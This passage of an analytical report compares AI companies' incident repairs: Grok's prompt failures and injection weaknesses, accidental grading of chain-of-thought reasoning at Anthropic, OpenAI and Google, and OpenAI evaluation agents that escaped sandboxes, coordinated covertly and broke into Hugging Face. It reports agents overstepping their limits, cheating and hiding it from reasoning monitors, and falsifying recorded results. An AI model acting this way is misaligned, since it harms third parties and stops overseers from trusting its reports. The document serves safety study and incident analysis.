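OpenAI widened its response partly on grounds of severity, arguing that it should treat problems with a model's behaviour as seriously as other safety risks, whether or not they involved flattery. But these problems also shared a weakness in the launch process, since OpenAI had studied several of them without letting the results stop a release. The response therefore most resembles a policy of fixing the cause, which in this case was the company's review process rather than the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI published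 no comparison of sycophancy with its other known issues, so there is no evidence that it followed a rule of fixing every problem that had looked as serious beforehand.

The promise also fell short of repairing all these problems. It applied only to new launches, so it didn't oblige OpenAI to fix hallucinations in the version of GPT-4o it had just restored. The company didn't give a threshold for blocking a launch, either. It couldn't block every model that made things up, because all language models sometimes do. If it blocked only models that were worse than their predecessors, it could keep releasing models with the same faults. A check at launch also wouldn't prevent failures during training, such as accidentally letting a grader see a model's reasoning.

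OpenAI made the promise a week after releasing the update, so the postmortem can't show whether the company kept it. The clearest evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because the model was deceptive or unreliable, along with the test results behind the decision. A later model that flattered people less wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI was also changing its training methods.

### Grok's prompt changes in February and May

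Grok had problems with unapproved changes as early as February 2025, when users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking for confirmation. xAI removed the line after users complained. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should", because users had been able to read the prompt and spot the problem (Fortune, 2025).

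That was close to the narrowest possible fix for the cause alone, and it didn't stop someone from making another unapproved change on 14 May. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the names of HBO's streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed the change, which it said had bypassed its existing review process.

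In the statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. The first two measures addressed how the May failure had happened. The third could also help with other failures, so the response went slightly beyond the cause-only rule.

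On 15 May, Grok had also cast doubt on whether six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this might have been a side effect of the unauthorised change, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. Yet TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompt xAI published afterwards still described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The repairs controlled who could edit the prompt but didn't require xAI to reconsider its existing instructions.

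### Could the May repairs have prevented July?

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him. xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before, which accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok repeated and reinforced the views of extremist users.

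If this account is right, a check on employees' edits to the prompt could easily have missed the problem, because the change was to other code. The check would have needed to cover every route text could take to reach Grok. A same-fault review in May could have looked for those routes.

Publishing the prompts didn't help either. The software developer Simon Willison found that the wording blamed for the failure had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. The company updated its public copy by hand, so it could differ from what Grok received. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use. Even then, someone would have had to notice the problem overnight, after the update was live.

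The monitoring team had the best chance of limiting the damage. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't switch Grok off on X until 3:13 pm, at least three hours later and about 16 hours after the update. The company hasn't explained what the team did after noticing the replies, or whether it had the authority to switch Grok off.

Better testing before release might have prevented the failure. xAI says it normally tests Grok with the kinds of users it has on X, but it didn't say whether the 7 July update went through those tests. Either the tests missed a problem that became obvious within hours, or the release process had a gap that let the update skip them. Members of Congress asked xAI whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).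 The answer would help show whether xAI released Grok with a known problem or failed to look for one.

### A bug or a weak model

xAI deleted the old instructions, reran the conversations that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also said it had "refactored the entire system", or reorganised the code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Deleting the instructions was a cause-only repair. Reorganising the code may have amounted to the same-fault policy if engineers searched for other leftover instructions, but xAI gave too little detail to tell.

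xAI's explanation may also have been incomplete. In a letter to lawmakers reported by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the failure "a bug, plain and simple" and said the underlying model was unaffected. But that model could already have been too easy to steer into harmful responses. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small change to the prompt could push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

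xAI had also been changing Grok's politics on purpose. By 6 July it had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to an account of New York Times tests in The Decoder. Willison initially suspected that a line of this kind in the published prompt was responsible, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed it on 8 July. The company later blamed the unpublished instructions. It said it had run experiments to identify the lines responsible, but to check whether the published line had contributed, outsiders would need the results and access to the same version of Grok.

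If the model was easily led into bad behavior, removing one set of instructions would leave it vulnerable to other bad instructions and to provocation by users. A review looking for other problems with the same cause would have had to examine the model's training as well as the code around it.

### Grok's later failures

Within a week, xAI had to fix two more problems in Grok 4, its newest model. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views. Willison reports that xAI added instructions for Grok to do its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity. These repairs were also narrow, although the instruction about identity could prevent more than the surname error.

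In November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a claim long associated with Holocaust denial, according to Newsday. DW reports that Grok later corrected the post. In March 2026, users who asked Grok for "vulgar" comments got racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism (Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*). Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, in which 97 fans died. LBC reported that many of the posts had been deleted, but that no change to Grok's protections against such requests had been announced.

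Grok's posts in these failures resembled its earlier ones, but the causes may have been different. The French post could have come from bad training data, while Grok wrote the March posts in response to users who asked for offensive material. Outsiders have grouped even less similar failures together. French prosecutors opened an investigation into X's algorithm in July 2025 and extended it to Grok's Holocaust denial in November and to sexual deepfakes in January 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. Jewish Insider reports that US senators cited both antisemitism and sexual images when they questioned the Pentagon's use of Grok.

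Another incident, in August 2026, may involve a weakness that xAI had known about for more than a year and a half. Users got Grok to repeat provocative claims from their own profiles, including a call to kill Musk, according to a second-hand report, InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). In December 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described how Grok's prompt included each user's name, handle and location, which attackers could use to target particular people. He had reported this and other problems to xAI, which closed all his reports as "Informational". In February 2025, another user showed that instructions hidden in posts on X could control Grok's answers.

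The attacks all exploit Grok's tendency to follow text written by users, and the July 2025 failure involved a similar weakness. If "Informational" meant that xAI considered the issue trivial, the equal-severity rule would probably not have required a repair after the May incident unless xAI had first rated the issue again. The Holocaust post gave the company good reason to do so.

### Comparing the two companies

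OpenAI announced the wider repair, and xAI's chatbot, Grok, later had several similar failures in public. This may not mean that the wider repair worked better, because Grok's failures are also much easier to find. Grok replies to people publicly on X, where journalists can search for its worst answers, while most ChatGPT conversations are private. Even if both chatbots failed equally often, Grok would have the longer public record.

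The products also differed, in that xAI wanted a chatbot that was willing to offend people. This probably made hateful replies more likely, whatever xAI fixed. OpenAI may also have been more careful before its failure, and that care could explain both its wider response and any better results.

Comparing problems within one company would be more informative. OpenAI could publish how often its models deceived users or made things up before and after it made these problems grounds for blocking a launch, along with the same figures for problems that don't block a launch. If only the launch-blocking problems became rarer, that would be some evidence that the wider repair had helped, unless OpenAI chose them because they were already becoming easier to fix.

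## Repeated accidental grading of models' reasoning

Users noticed the failures of ChatGPT and Grok within days. Mistakes in training can go unnoticed for much longer, because outsiders can't see the training and the finished model may behave normally. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally let the training signal depend on a model's chain of thought, or at least let a grader see it. Anthropic had done so more than once, and critics argued that it should have fixed more after the earlier errors.

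### Why developers hide reasoning from graders

A model's written reasoning is one of the best places to look for cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o check the work of the company's most advanced model at the time on programming tasks. GPT-4o was much better at spotting cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

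Reading a model's reasoning to catch cheating stops working if the reasoning affects the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 10 points whenever its code passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, so they earn 3 points on average. Cheating always passes, but the grader takes off 5 points if the model admits it in its reasoning. Cheating openly then earns 5 points and cheating silently earns 10. Over many attempts, the model drifts towards silent cheating without having to plan it. The developer sees fewer admissions and may think the penalty is working.

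Developers who keep reasoning away from graders are giving up a useful signal during training so that they can trust the reasoning later.

### Anthropic's three exposures

The earliest known case involved Claude Opus 4. Citing Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Redwood Research thinks the company hadn't decided whether to avoid training on reasoning at all. If so, it's debatable whether this was an incident, since there was no clear rule to break. The obvious fix was to make the rule clear. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

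In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research thinks even so few samples could have affected the model's behaviour, because the last part of training can be especially influential.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released to a small group of customers, disclosed the largest exposure. A different technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6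 had been trained with two separate faults of this kind.

Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader doesn't always do damage. If a program only checks whether the total in a spreadsheet is right, also receiving the reasoning makes no difference. But in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score how good a response seems, and it could well have affected their scores. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

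One slightly worrying result came from SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a secret side task without being caught. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought it plausible that the error had some effect on such abilities, though a more capable model might have improved anyway.

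### Would a wider check have found the larger error?

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the small error. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and building a process to catch most such errors before training a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, but the few-hours estimate is easy to check.

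Suppose someone had read exactly what the reward code received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the reader would have found eight on average, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 4,000. The 8% figure is for Mythos Preview, and the share may have been lower in the earlier models. But even at 1%, the reader would have had a 63% chance of finding at least one.

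The small error was much harder to find by random sampling. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of including an exposed one, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 episodes. If 8% of those had the larger error, the sample would also include about 2,400 episodes with that error. Anthropic therefore probably didn't find the small error by random sampling, or it would have found the larger one too.

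The scope of the search matters as much as its size. The two errors had different technical causes, so engineers who looked only for other copies of the first bug could have missed the second. They needed to look for any grader that could see reasoning. An extent of condition review can also miss problems if it defines the fault too narrowly. The sample also had to cover every kind of task, because an audit of programming tasks alone would have missed all three affected areas in Mythos Preview. Whoever read the sample had to know that graders shouldn't see reasoning, which may not have been obvious to everyone after the confusion over Opus 4.

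Redwood also suggests an automated test in which engineers take a random set of attempts, change only the chain of thought, and see whether the scores change. The test would miss graders that receive the reasoning and ignore it, but those are less likely to do harm.

A check in February would probably have been too late for Opus 4.6, but in time for part of Mythos Preview's training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the company rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning that month after noticing signs of cheating. If engineers had found the larger error then, they could have kept it out of the rest of the run.

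The equal-severity rule wouldn't have led the company to the larger error, because nobody had recorded it. The company might also have rated the small error so low that nearly everything else on its list would have qualified for repair. Searching for the same fault would have taken much less work and was much more likely to find the larger error.

### A repair to the whole training process

Redwood concedes that the exposures didn't undermine one of Anthropic's central safeguards, since the company's safety claims didn't rely much on readable reasoning. The April risk update supports this. Anthropic expresses little confidence there that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and makes only the weaker claim that Mythos Preview probably can't reason about something at length, step by step, without writing it down.

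The exposures may therefore have deserved a fairly low severity rating by Anthropic's own standards. Redwood is more concerned about future mistakes the same process could let through. For example, a company might accidentally train a model on its safety tests, and the model could then pass them without being any safer. A capable model could also exploit a small gap in monitoring. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies hand more development work to AI.

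This is an argument for the same-cause policy, and the misconfigured filter that let unwanted transcripts into Anthropic's training data gives it some support.

Anthropic partly agreed with the criticism. In its April update, it acknowledged errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and admitted that its standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models. Its closest thing to a reply was a 31 August post that doesn't mention Redwood. In that post, Anthropic reported that it had traced the leaked reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training tasks, and had found other problems caused by years of messy code while investigating. It was also creating tasks faster than its staff and automated checks could review them.

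In April, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the software. Every task and reward now has to follow an agreed specification, with technical measures to prevent graders from seeing the models' reasoning. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its production mix for faults including broken instructions, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. It put them back only after they were fixed.

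The wider repair may have dealt with a more dangerous problem than the exposed reasoning, namely training tasks that models could cheat on. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the other models Anthropic tested, including several public ones, behaved as badly. The experiment used only faulty tasks, so it probably exaggerates the effect of a few in a normal training run. Still, it suggests that fixing only the exposed reasoning would have left a serious problem in place.

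The rebuild took far more work than the couple of person-weeks in Redwood's estimate, but that estimate was for a process to catch faulty tasks before training, whereas Anthropic replaced much of the system that produced them. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Leaks of reasoning didn't stop completely, either.

### OpenAI's scan of earlier training runs

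OpenAI's response, published in May 2026, focused on the accidental grading itself. The automated scan that found cases in several released models looked for any exposure of reasoning to graders rather than one particular bug, so it could find cases with different technical causes. A grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes.

OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure had done any harm. Buck Shlegeris reviewed a draft of its findings for Redwood Research, and the company added information to its post in response to his questions. The evidence came in several parts:

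- Graders that could see the reasoning gave roughly the same scores as graders that couldn't.
- A measure of how well monitors can use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put training pressure on models' reasoning and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents had.

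Shlegeris concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would have had about deploying the affected models. It ruled out a large, obvious effect but was less able to rule out a small, important one. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions are worded differently, and an effect on 1% of scores could easily go unnoticed among those disagreements.

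Shlegeris gives an example of what OpenAI could have missed. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score each time. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 episodes in every million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Shlegeris thinks the training run might have contained ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. If so, those episodes would still contain about 150 million tokens, which could be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the desire without changing the rest of its reasoning.

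Shlegeris estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training hid something of this kind. He thinks monitors would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do serious damage, because it would need to reason about its actions. The bigger problem would be that researchers had missed evidence of bad goals, and that later models trained on its outputs might pick up those goals.

His assessment also depends on some trust in OpenAI. Staff told him his example was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. If he had assumed the company was choosing its evidence to reassure people, he wouldn't have found the case convincing.

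After similar mistakes, OpenAI learned more about how serious its exposures had been, which would help it compare them with its other problems, while Anthropic found and fixed more faults of other kinds.

### Routes that don't count as accidents

A model's reasoning can also become less reliable because developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and a new model can inherit a habit of leaving things out. In its April update, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

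Training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, even if no grader sees the reasoning. If a model learns never to mention cheating in its answers, it may stop mentioning it in its chain of thought too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely an effect of training, but he puts more weight on the models' failure to distinguish clearly between thinking and answering than on the accidental exposures.

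*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes another route, through a common penalty that discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour during training. In its experiments, models trained with the penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

Shlegeris thinks it is very plausible that inherited habits and spillover from answers matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. So he thinks it would be a mistake for companies or activists to focus too much on keeping graders away from reasoning.

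This is close to an equal-severity argument. Accidental grading is worth preventing because it could make models' reasoning unreliable. If other known practices could do as much of the same harm or more, a company has just as much reason to deal with them. The accident gets more attention because someone broke a rule. Training on older models' text is a deliberate choice, so it doesn't count as an incident and may never get a postmortem, however much damage it does.

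But Shlegeris doesn't endorse the full equal-severity rule. He compares only threats to readable reasoning, so his argument doesn't imply that a company should fix its chatbot's flattery or its leaky sandbox. He also judges the threats by what he knew after the accident, and doesn't rate the other threats separately. Elsewhere in the review, he makes a same-cause argument that AI companies need working practices that reliably prevent this type of mistake.

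The order of repairs could also depend on how much work each one takes. Redwood thinks a couple of person-weeks would prevent most accidental grading, while a company that stopped training on older models' text might have to rebuild much of its method. If inherited habits did five times as much harm but took fifty times as much work to address, it would still make sense to fix the grading first. The company should still record its decision on inheritance, so that people don't assume the reasoning is reliable once the graders are fixed.

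### What a penalty did at Google

In October 2026, Google provided some of the clearest measurements of the harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

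During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, it took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more and hiding it more often.

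Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the grader's seeing the reasoning caused the decline, which counts slightly against Shlegeris's view that spillover from answers may matter more. But a single small run is weak evidence about much longer ones. And if both runs started with the same habits inherited from older models, comparing them can't tell us much about the effect of those habits.

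Google's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because Google's penalty depended directly on what the model wrote about shortcuts, while OpenAI's graders gave almost the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. The share of episodes in which the grader could see the reasoning is therefore a poor measure of severity unless the developer also knows how much the reasoning affected the scores.

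The example team's register has the same gap. It rated "reasoning visible to a grader" at $60,000 a year, which may be far too high if the reasoning doesn't affect the grader's scores, or far too low if admitting to cheating lowers them. Before ranking the problem, the team could find out which is true by changing the reasoning in a few hundred old attempts and grading them again.

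## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran software that checked its models' chains of thought during much of their training and most of their internal coding work, but not during its cybersecurity evaluations. In July, agents in those evaluations escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Days earlier, OpenAI had repaired the service they escaped through, because agents had already used it to get online. It announced a much wider repair in August, so the case shows one company trying a narrow fix and then a wide one.

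### The first repair

The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software through a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could fetch packages from the internet, much like the path in the example team's register. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, but they shared this service.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board, according to OpenAI's technical report.

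On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents carried on until the load caused an outage late on 4 July.

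OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and took the service offline. Over two days, staff revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new runs a shared login, blocked the route to administrator access, limited the requests agents could make and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repair held at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But agents found a different flaw and were online again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. That afternoon they set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alarm the day before.

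The first repair roughly followed the cause-only rule, but it wasn't careless. Staff fixed several faults that had contributed to the outage, and the agents needed a new flaw to get out again.

### What the first repair left in place

The message board was a known issue by 27 June, assuming the responders wrote down what they found. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't know that it existed or how much it mattered. If they had, they might have treated the outage as a problem with the agents as well as the server, and waited longer before restarting the evaluations.

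OpenAI's August technical report says that, with hindsight, some of these early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its blog post that month says they "should" have. The decision of 27 June deserves some allowance for hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, and this may have looked like more of the same. The weak follow-up in May is harder to excuse, because agents had reached the internet in runs where OpenAI had forbidden it, even if doing so looked harmless.

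The monitoring gap also remained. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, and a monitor tuned on one attack should do well on that attack. An alarm is also not enough by itself, since the run continued after one went off on 27 June.

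The evaluation was another problem. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. ExploitGym's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI could have counted the unsolved ones from its own results. Removing all 198 could have made the test worse at showing what the strongest models can do, since some may only be very hard. OpenAI could also have limited how long agents kept trying, which might have helped because agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

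Finally, rebuilding the service deleted the old messages but didn't change the model behind most of the July activity, and that model had already learned to look for ways to leave new ones. OpenAI had trained it while the first message board was running. During one of its training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and some were rewarded for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply.

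In a same-fault review on 5 July, reviewers would have looked for other ways out of the sandbox. They might not have found the flaw that agents used next, which was unknown at the time, but they could have persuaded OpenAI to remove the package service from the sandboxes, as it did after the breach. In a same-cause review, they would have asked why agents kept trying to get out, which would have led them to the unsolved tasks and the training. The equal-severity rule would have helped only if someone had already rated the monitoring gap or the unsolved tasks as serious, and OpenAI hasn't published any such ratings.

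### The August plan

OpenAI published its plan on 26 August. It groups the measures by type of work: security, monitoring, training and incident response. Grouping them by reach makes it easier to compare them with the first repair:

| What the measures deal with | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Causes of this incident | Restricting or replacing the package service; training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents; clearer rules on who can stop a run |
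| Similar faults elsewhere | Stronger isolation for all high-risk research work; required monitoring of reasoning; the 30-minute rule for severe alarms; regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences |
| Other serious risks | Searches for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet; monitoring for sabotage and deception; safety tests for models used only inside the company; the pause in training |

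The isolation measures are the clearest improvement on the first repair. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. The design is based on the assumption that agents will sometimes defeat one layer, so it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the next flaw. The requirement also covers research work that had no part in the incident. This is the same-fault policy with the fault defined broadly as any way for an agent to get out.

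OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol was the less active of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has therefore based its cutoff on a model that failed, much as the equal-severity rule bases its cutoff on known issues. But OpenAI ranks models by capability rather than danger, and a weaker model in an insecure sandbox could do more harm than a stronger one in a secure sandbox. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, reports gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July, before OpenAI announced the new requirement.

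#### The 30-minute rule

For the most severe alarms, responders should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

However, the alarm of 27 June was real. Responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing, and staff let the agents continue. A rule about false alarms might not have changed that decision, so the escalation rules that OpenAI is still developing matter a lot. They will define which behaviour staff must escalate and how staff should respond. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had happened by June.

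Hugging Face counted about 17,600 agent actions over roughly two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. That is about 290 an hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do, so agents working at that pace could take nearly 300 more actions before anyone stopped them. In July, a pause within an hour of the first signs would have been soon enough to prevent the breach, but once the attack was under way, an hour would have been too long to prevent damage. OpenAI eventually wants severe alarms to shut down the activity automatically.

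#### Safe stopping and the training pause

OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for asking for clarification or stopping when a task is broken. This addresses a cause of the incident and could also prevent many other failures, because agents encounter broken tasks in ordinary work too.

This training will be hard to get right. If agents earn a reward for stopping, they may learn to call difficult tasks impossible, and a developer can easily catch this only on tasks it knows are solvable. The graders judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, so OpenAI has to keep them from penalising what the agent writes in its reasoning. Google accidentally penalised its model's reasoning in its small training run.

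OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. By late August, some research was resuming under the new controls, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause freed staff to work on security and safety, as grounding the shuttle had done at NASA. Of OpenAI's responses, the pause was the least directly connected to the cause, because the model behind most of the attack was never intended for release and the company had already shut it down in July.

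OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the capabilities of Astra, its next model, so it would probably have made some of these changes anyway. The plan goes far beyond the cause-only rule but doesn't follow the equal-severity rule either. Nearly every measure concerns agents, their training or the systems that contain them. OpenAI hasn't said which of its other known problems looked as serious in June, or whether it considered them.

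### An outside investigation with narrow limits

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the main July message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

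Wijk and her colleagues also corrected an early account of the cause. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. According to Wijk and her colleagues, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board, but they thought the scoring software would reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

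The two accounts suggest different repairs. Hiding the solutions better would have done little to stop agents that could already produce the answers. Telling the agents how OpenAI would score the test, or giving them a way to report an impossible task, might have helped more.

The investigation can't show whether OpenAI's repairs were broad enough. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the origins of the behaviour in training, OpenAI's planned remediation, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which includes the first repair, but nearly all the records the investigators examined came from 7 July or later.

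OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. The cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scoring software rather than people. But a monitor that reads a falsified record could miss something more serious, so any repair that relies on monitoring also requires OpenAI to protect the records.

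### Ordinary security or misaligned agents

People who disagree about what went wrong in July also disagree about what OpenAI should repair. McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, treats the breach mainly as a failure of containment, in which long-established security practices still decide the outcome. There is good evidence for this view. OpenAI gave many runs the same login, didn't run its monitors on the evaluations, and restarted the evaluations without combining what its teams had seen. Calling all this misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, can make ordinary failures of security and management sound more exotic than they were.

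Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), however, reports warnings from researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in, and agents did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others. If most agents would join an attack like this, the company has to find every serious flaw in its defences before hundreds of agents do.

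The first repair was a weak test of containment because OpenAI left a shared service with an internet connection within the agents' reach. Its failure seems to support the second view, but a sandbox without such a service might have contained the agents.

One of OpenAI's later experiments suggests that using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, instead of the evaluation's sparse setup, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This repair doesn't fit neatly into either view. OpenAI already had both the instructions and the software, and wouldn't have needed to retrain the model or rebuild the network. The result is preliminary, and a test of maximum capability can't include every safeguard, but such a test could at least include clear instructions about what is off limits.

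The August plan is least specific about management. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the missed warnings, and OpenAI was still reviewing why they hadn't led to an earlier response. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. This is hard to accept because agents had set up message boards and reached the internet in both May and July, and more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by OpenAI's models.

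### Searches of old logs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

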